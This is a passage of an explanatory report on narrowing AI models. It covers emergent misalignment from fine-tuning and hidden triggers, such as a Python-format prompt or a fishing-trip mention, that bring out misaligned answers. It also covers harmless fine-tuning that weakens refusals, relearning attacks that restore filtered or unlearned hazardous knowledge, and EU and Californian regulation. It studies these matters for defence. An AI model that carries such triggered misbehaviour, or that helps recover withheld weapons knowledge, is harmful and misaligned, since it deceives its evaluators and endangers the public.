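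When models were trained on reckless medical advice, stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill, which is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result for financial advice. Early stopping therefore seems to work best when the training task is very different from the behaviour one wants to protect. A persona can explain both cases if writing flawed code draws less on a villainous persona than giving dangerous advice does, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

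### Undoing the change, or hiding it

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code, and about 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

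Good data can also prevent the effect if a company mixes it in from the start. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000 examples. Misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad answers, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the tests.

Dubiński and colleagues showed why a good test result may not be enough. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as Python text. The rate rose to 25.0%, and was still 22.3% for a model whose training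 data contained only 20% insecure code.

The trigger can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip. It had learned to behave badly under a condition that ordinary questions didn't meet.

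Later training on good examples is more effective at removing such triggers. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, a large improvement but still about ten times its rate without the prompt. The educational control also looks less reassuring than it did in 2025. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled the educational requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

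### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Companies rarely train a model on answers they know to be bad. A more common problem is that harmless training makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained each model on each collection once and measured how many of its answers to harmful requests got the worst rating:

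| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" suggests that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that practice in following instructions conflicts with refusing them. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals to the Alpaca dataset helped only partly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was still around 20%.

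Results for newer models are mixed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small open models on harmless data such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally increased early in training and then declined. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as before, Llama-3.2-1B was less safe, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics made Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained the same model on the same mathematics collection, so differences in how the two studies trained and tested it must account for much of the disagreement.

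*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Harmless fine-tuning therefore weakens refusals in some cases but not all, and the problem has persisted since 2023. These studies tested small open models, so they are poor evidence about the leading closed models of 2026.

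Training on good answers can also make a model behave badly on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, although the most unpopular ones caused more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people. This does not always happen, since Domingues and colleagues' harmless controls caused almost no change.

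### What a company should test

Fine-tuning a bank's chatbot on accurate, helpful answers is unlikely to make it recommend crime. It is more likely to make the chatbot refuse harmful requests less reliably, or pick up bad habits from careless answers in the old records. The bank should remove those answers before training, and compare the model before and after on questions unrelated to banking.

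Some of those questions should use the bank's own system prompt and the format of its training examples, because Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly in settings that resembled their training. Staff should also read a sample of the answers. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained one model on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and their automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A bank that relied only on such a judge might conclude that the model's values had changed, when the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation.

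One training run is not enough for a reliable result, since several of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in only one of two runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the training and the tests, and trying the settings that users can choose. This costs more, but most companies can afford to fine-tune a small correction several times. Saving intermediate versions also lets the bank choose one that has learned the job and still behaves well elsewhere.

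If the bank fine-tunes a closed model through its developer, it may not be able to save those versions, and the developer has to provide more of the protection. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests training methods that developers could apply to customers' data, and evaluates them partly by whether the model can still learn harmless tasks. Domingues and colleagues say such methods reduce emergent misalignment but do not eliminate it. If a system prompt and retrieval work well enough, the bank can skip fine-tuning and avoid the problem.

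## Can a capable model be made narrow?

A system prompt leaves a model's abilities intact, and fine-tuning for one job usually does too. The bank might instead want a model that is narrow in competence, such as a chatbot that knows banking thoroughly but could not help anyone break into a computer network, even if someone stole its weights. A developer could try to build one by training only on data from one field, by leaving dangerous material out of broad training data, or by removing abilities from a general model after training.

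### Training only on the narrow task

Training on narrow data works in some fields. GraphCast learned only from weather records, and the chess models only from games. Michaud and colleagues point out that a self-driving car does not need training on internet text, but they also devised a task that networks learned only when they were also trained on other tasks.

In this task, a network reads a string of ones and zeros. The string begins with a few switches, and each switch stands for a question about certain digits in the rest of it. Suppose there are two switches followed by six digits. When only switch A is on, the network must say whether the first three digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Switch B does the same for the last three, and turning both on covers all six. For the digits 101100, the answer is "even" for A, "odd" for B, and "odd" for both together, because there are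 three ones in total. The network has to learn which digits belong to which switch from examples and their answers.

Michaud and colleagues used four switches and 64 digits. Each switch governed four digits, so the composite question, with all four switches on, involved 16 digits. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple questions and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite question, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the composite question alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

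The composite question is hard to learn alone because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 digits does no better than a coin toss, since the digit it ignores reverses the answer half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple questions let a network find the digits four at a time and then combine the four answers. Michaud and colleagues think the successful networks did this in successive layers. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably.

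If real skills build on each other in this way, a model trained only on advanced material may fail where a general model succeeds. This may partly explain why general models do so well at specialised work. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is outside it. Even in their experiment, the only other skills the networks needed were the four simpler ones that the composite skill depended on, so they did not have to train on everything.

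### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also keep most of a model's breadth and withhold one subject from its training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models. Their team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and withheld biology that might help someone make a weapon.

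To decide what to withhold, the researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Their stricter filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A less strict filter sent some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

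It was harder to measure what knowledge the models lacked. The usual test, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, but a model can get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, they hid the choices and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored near chance on this version and showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

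They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had withheld. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. Circuit breakers, which Yunis and colleagues used to keep models on topic, stopped working after a little fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing about the withheld subject from the same fine-tuning.

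O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not much, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only fairly harmless material. Filtering therefore protects best when the withheld knowledge is scarce, and much less when anyone could find it in a library.

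Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filter lowered a model's accuracy on dangerous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, the 33% reduction Anthropic reported. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment could not have shown a large effect. The filter did not significantly lower scores on the harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost accuracy.

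This can easily go wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on their synthetic test documents, but when they added it as a second check on real data, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because a news report about Syria may contain only one paragraph about a disease. But keeping the report carries a risk, since even short passages can teach a model something, as the scraps of French in GPT-2's data did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a finer filter. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it while keeping biology. A small classifier labelled every token, and the researchers either hid the medical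 tokens from the model or left them in the text but did not train the model to predict them.

The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After training with the medical tokens hidden, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with a 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and none in more distant subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was still far smaller than those that cause the most concern.

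Removing a subject from a model's training data can make it easier to train the model to refuse questions about that subject. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. It probably only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for two withheld subjects.

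Commercial developers say little about their data filtering. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered the training data of its open model, gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The version that Wallace and colleagues trained for biology could use a web browser, so it could still have looked up missing facts.

### When the prompt contains the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested this weakness. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a question about each one that only an expert could answer from memory. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they answered well when the prompt included the abstract because they could still read and use the information in it.

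Circuit breakers helped when the prompt included biology text, because they impaired the models' ability to use it. Filtering and circuit breakers together also resisted some attacks better than either did alone. But no combination protected a model from an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model. That is reassuring if the paper contains a simple answer, but less so if the attacker needs help understanding it or combining it with many others. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from the weakness by giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted researcher is using the model.

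Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can find.

### Pruning a general model

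All of these filters require the developer to pretrain a model from scratch. A company that already has a general model would rather prune it, which means deleting the parts it does not need. Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two families of the switch questions. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping its ability to answer one family. A little retraining could often restore some of its ability to answer the other, because the two skills shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied between networks.

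They had more success when they first trained the networks further on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the weights:

*R* = Σ_*g* √(Σ_*i* *θ*ᵢ²)

Here *g* is a neuron, and the inner sum covers its weights *θ*ᵢ. The penalty treats each neuron's weights as a block, so training tends to shrink whole neurons to almost nothing unless the task needs them. After training with this penalty, Michaud and colleagues could prune more heavily, and retraining no longer brought back the unwanted family.

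They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion weights, into a specialist in the programming language Python. They estimated how much each component contributed to predicting Python code, deleted the least important ones and retrained the rest on more Python. For a given size and amount of data, this produced a better specialist than either training a new network or distilling one from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. So a company that already has a general model should probably start from it, even if it wants only a small, specialised one.

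However, deleting components at random worked about as well. Random pruning did more damage at first, but the difference disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301 at the same point. So the method had not found a set of "Python neurons" that could be separated from the rest.

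A better method might still find one. Michaud and colleagues describe their pruning strategy as simple, and some of its estimates were poor. The estimated importance of neurons correlated well with the real effect of deleting them (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but for the channels that carry information between layers, the correlation was only 0.05, so the "targeted" pruning of those channels was close to random.

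The main limitation for safety is that they tested the pruned language models only on Python. A model that has lost half its neurons might still write French or explain how a virus spreads. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested general ability in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*. They removed 25% of the weights of Llama3-8B to make specialists, which kept 92% of the original performance at summarising Korean legal texts, 83% on English medical questions and 94% at judging the sentiment of Chinese shopping text. In further tests, other specialists cut from the same model averaged 51.4 on general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 64.1 for the original. Zhao and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted to save computing power without losing too much else, but it also means that a smaller model is not necessarily narrow.

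### Unlearning and the relearning test

Unlearning is more selective than pruning. It makes a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills, ideally without affecting anything else. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces a meaningless internal representation, while its representations of other text stay the same. The model then answers questions on the unwanted subject badly.

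A model that answers badly after unlearning may still have the knowledge. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often covers an old ability with a thin "wrapper", and unlearning could do the same. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a way to check. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn 100 unrelated facts. A tester retrains it on 50 of them and asks about the other 50. The retraining did not mention those, so if the model can now answer, they must still have been in its weights. The paper cites an earlier study of leading unlearning methods in which models recovered more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

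Newer methods do better, at least against mild attacks. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compared several on a test where guessing would score about 35%. With most methods, the model's accuracy initially fell below 40%, but it rose above 45% after one round of training on similar but different material and to around 50% after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40% throughout. This is a clear improvement, but a test of only five rounds is little evidence of what a well-funded attacker could recover.

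The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can quickly restore forgotten knowledge. It also cites a finding that existing unlearning methods are about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, since both mostly hide knowledge. After unlearning, a model may also treat words from the forgotten subject as a trigger and answer badly whenever they appear, even in a harmless question.

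One promising remedy is to discard the original weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first makes a model unlearn something and then trains a new network to imitate its answers. The new network starts without the hidden knowledge and has little chance to learn it, because the unlearned model's answers no longer reveal it. The new network resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did. Training a new network takes a lot of computing power, so the paper also proposes adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then training that copy to imitate the unlearned one. This takes less computing power but gives less protection. Developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run could unlearn first and gain some of the benefit with little extra computation.

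### Confining a skill to removable parts

A skill may be easier to remove if the developer decides in advance where the network will store it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights each training example can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved this method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia.

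The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles that a classifier labelled as biology could change only this part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Filtering fails whenever the classifier misses a document, because the model then learns from it like any other. With Shilov and colleagues' method, the model soon stores the subject mainly in the reserved part, so even unlabelled examples mostly change that part. The researchers measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish. They trained one model on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary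 model trained on 965,000 tokens of it.

They also measured how much fine-tuning each version of the Wikipedia model needed before it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

| How the developer removed biology | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
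| Confining biology to a reserved part and deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

Confining biology therefore protected as well as the stricter filter and let the model keep more of its knowledge of chemistry and medicine, but it made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. The model had only 254 million weights, and Shilov and colleagues expect that it could still use biology supplied in a prompt.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million weights four separate modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The five versions they tested performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data. Deleting a module protected against malicious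 fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method recovered nearly everything it had been made to unlearn. When half the training data had no labels, the modules worked better than filtering.

This could let a developer give the public a version of a powerful model that lacks some dangerous skills, and give a vetted laboratory a version that still has them. Anthropic instead relies on safeguards around shared weights for Fable and Mythos.

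The method is not ready for that. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the company, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to any production model and may never do so. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights and measured only how well they predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Larger models lost more from deleting a module, relative to their complete versions, but they still had more knowledge of the deleted subject than smaller models did. A developer worried about a specific danger needs to know how much the model can still do, which a large relative loss does not show.

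### Skills that resist separation

Anthropic also raises the possibility that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Software security is probably the clearest example. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 100 characters but copies in whatever the user types. Both a programmer repairing the program and an attacker exploiting it have to notice that nothing checks the length and realise that a longer name would overwrite the data stored next to it. The programmer then adds a length check, while the attacker works out what to write over the neighbouring data. A model without the skill they share would be bad at finding ordinary mistakes in code.

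The training data overlap in the same way. A filter can look for documents about a particular virus, but a model can learn to notice a missing length check from almost any good code, programming course or discussion of a bug, so a developer could remove hacking manuals and still leave most of what a model needs to find flaws.

Anthropic experimented with reducing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the model's system card that these skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, although the newer model was more capable overall. The effort may therefore have worked, but a similar score cannot show whether the model lacked the additional skill or merely did not display it.

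Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, specifically for cybersecurity, and attributed the model's skill to general improvements. Quartz (2026) reports that in one set of tests it found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But it produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents this gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

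That explanation is only partly convincing, because Mythos Preview had become very good at writing exploits without such training. Opus 5 may write fewer exploits because it is a less capable model, in which case a more capable successor could catch up without any offensive training. Still, the results suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are at least partly different skills. A company that wants a model to repair software may be able to get one that is poor at writing exploits, but that model would still be able to find the flaws.

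Michaud and colleagues end with a more general version of this question. If a general model's intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to copy the useful ones into a small model and leave out the rest. If it comes from a single method of reasoning that the model applies to everything, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to build. Their switch questions suggest that the answer could be between these two. The networks that learned the composite question probably answered it by combining their answers to the simple questions, so removing the simple skills would have destroyed the composite one too.

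## Should safety rules attach to the model or to its use?

Developers cannot yet reliably restrict a capable model to a single task, so a narrow product usually runs on a broad model. A law can regulate the product, the model or both. Rules for the product can depend on who uses it and for what purpose, while rules for the model affect everything people build on it. The European Union first drafted rules for uses, then added rules for models before finishing its law.

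### How the EU came to regulate both

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed an AI Act in 2021. The proposal distinguished between unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A system's category depended mainly on its intended purpose. The Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. A bank would therefore have heavy duties for software that scores borrowers and light ones for a chatbot that explains its accounts, even if both ran on the same language model.

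Attaching rules to use works for a system built for one task, but a base model has no single purpose. While negotiating the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The final Act, published in July 2024, applies separately to AI systems and to these models, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

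The EU AI Act, which Wang and colleagues quote in their paper on regulation, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other systems. Because this definition is based on what a model can do, the model behind a bank's chatbot is still general-purpose.

The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must document it, give information about it to the businesses that build on it and publish a summary of its training content. Some models also carry what the Act calls systemic risk, because their capabilities are advanced enough to threaten public health, security or society as a whole. Their providers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from attackers and report serious incidents.

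### Thresholds of computing power

The Act does not specify how much generality counts as significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the definition. They are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the law.

The law firm Freshfields summarises them in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). A model is presumably general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Act itself sets a second threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to carry systemic risk, although the provider can present evidence that it does not.

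A common estimate of a language model's training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model reads in training. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. It would have passed the first threshold by a factor of three and missed the second by a factor of about thirty.

The lower threshold is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, and the range of tasks the model can do well can override it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the guidelines' example of a model that generates text and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech well. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide enough range of tasks.

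According to Freshfields, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines assume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

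Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near these limits. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026), for example, some experiments used 2,000 training examples, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. Suppose that the bank fine-tunes a model of that size on 2,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. The model reads 3 million tokens, so

*C* ≈ 6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

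A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 130,000 times as much. If the bank used a million past enquiries instead of 2,000 examples, it would still fall short by a factor of more than 250.

If the bank knows the original figure, it only needs to compare token counts, because fine-tuning and pretraining involve the same number of weights and *N* cancels out. The bank becomes a provider only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third as many tokens as pretraining did. For GPT-3, that threshold would be 100 billion tokens, or 200 million of the bank's examples used once each.

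The test spares thousands of businesses duties they could not realistically fulfil. But it measures how much training a company did, when what matters is how the model changed. A few thousand examples can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and removing its refusals can take even less. In defence of the test, a small amount of fine-tuning mostly exposes abilities the original model already had. The original provider is better placed to look for those abilities, provided it tests its model with the refusals removed.

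### Which rules apply now

Shortly before most of the Act was due to take effect, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It did so through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. European Parliament Research notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

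The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that these duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

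| Rule | What it applies to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | Particular practices | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Models | In force for models released since 2 August 2025; older ones have until 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Systems with a listed purpose | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Systems in those products | From 2 August 2028 |

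The EU can already fine a company over its general-purpose model, but the main duties for high-risk uses, which were central to the 2021 proposal, will not apply for at least a year.

The newest ban combines the two approaches. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not release a system that is intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or business using a system breaks the ban only by using it for that purpose. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council regulation, providers may still develop the underlying technical capability. The ban therefore limits what a product lets users do, regardless of what its underlying model can do.

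The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of a general-purpose model and any system based on it when the same company makes both, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the administration of justice. National authorities still supervise, for example, a chatbot that a bank builds on another company's model.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, also relies on training compute. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that builds a chatbot on such a model is not covered merely because it writes a system prompt.

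### The argument for regulating uses

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang and colleagues argue that a general model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have so little in common. Older systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants all helped people make decisions about other people, so the same concerns about fairness and transparency applied to each. A language model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce software. Children's stories raise questions about suitable content, contracts about invented facts and client confidentiality, and software about security flaws.

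A single rule for the model would have to ignore the details of each use and rely on the technical properties that all uses share, such as the model's size and training compute. These properties are easy to measure but predict most harms poorly. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

A known use also makes testing easier. The developer of a credit-scoring system can check its predictions against past loans. Evaluators of a general model have to test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are little like the work people later give the model.

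Some proposed laws overlook the difference between narrow and general AI. New Mexico's HB 60 would require developers to disclose the factors in the data behind a system's output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score based on income and debts, but hardly for a model trained on much of the internet. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying sparingly on technical measures such as compute, and looking for ways to prevent harm throughout the chain of events that leads to it.

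Supporters of model rules can accept nearly all of the argument for regulating use when the harm comes from a particular product, such as biased hiring software. The argument is less convincing for hacking or weapons, because someone who plans to hack a hospital will not declare that use to a regulator, and a thief who steals a model's weights will not declare any use at all.

### The argument for regulating models

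If a base model can write working exploits, so can most products built on it, once a user gets past the restrictions. One thorough assessment of the model could inform every company that uses it. Without that assessment, each company would have to examine the same model itself, and few have the expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated network for models to attack, but a bank that wants a chatbot for its savings accounts would not do the same.

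Companies may not know how reliably their fine-tuning works. Choi and colleagues examined the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models. None of it included how often training failed, and only three models came with results from more than one training run. In one experiment, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly on 2,000 examples to recognise invented answers. Most runs were about 97% accurate, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. Whoever runs the training can count such failures across runs, which is impossible for a customer who receives one finished model. The study measured ordinary performance, but hidden dangers should be even harder for a customer to find.

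Defenders of use-based rules can reply that testing a model reveals little about how a product built on it will behave. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, and Microsoft's diagnostic panel improved general models' results without changing the models.

They can also object to using compute to decide which models deserve attention. As better data and methods make training more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. A developer could filter the most dangerous material out of the training data and then use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and the law would still presume that the model carried systemic risk.

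That last objection is weaker, because a provider can challenge the presumption with evidence. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so compute is mainly used to choose which models to examine first. Compute is still a much better guide to a language model's general ability than to any particular danger.

The two positions largely concern different harms, so they conflict less than they appear to. A biased loan decision depends on how a bank uses a system, so the bank should be responsible for it. A model's ability to write software exploits is in its weights, and only the developer can examine that ability properly before release. However, the bank needs information from the developer to meet its own responsibility.

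The EU's July 2026 amendment strengthens one way of getting that information. When a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A provider can easily avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If cautious providers do this, their customers could have to find another provider or choose a use that the Act does not list as high-risk.

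### Where a model ends

Regulating models and systems separately also requires a boundary between them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents to look for one. The review found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, but only 43 of an AI model and related terms. Many official definitions are based on the same Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) documents and repeat their ambiguities.

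For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained weights. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this definition, the bank's system prompt, document search and payment limits belong to the system. Fine-tuning changes the model, and a low-rank correction seems to be part of the model too, since it consists of trained weights. Fable and Mythos are two systems built around one model.

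The distinction between a model and its use can determine who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to generate the material.

A remedy applied to the system can also leave a problem in the model. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5. It let the service return after OpenAI added more disclosures for users, but Sun and colleagues point out that some of the data may have remained in the model's weights.

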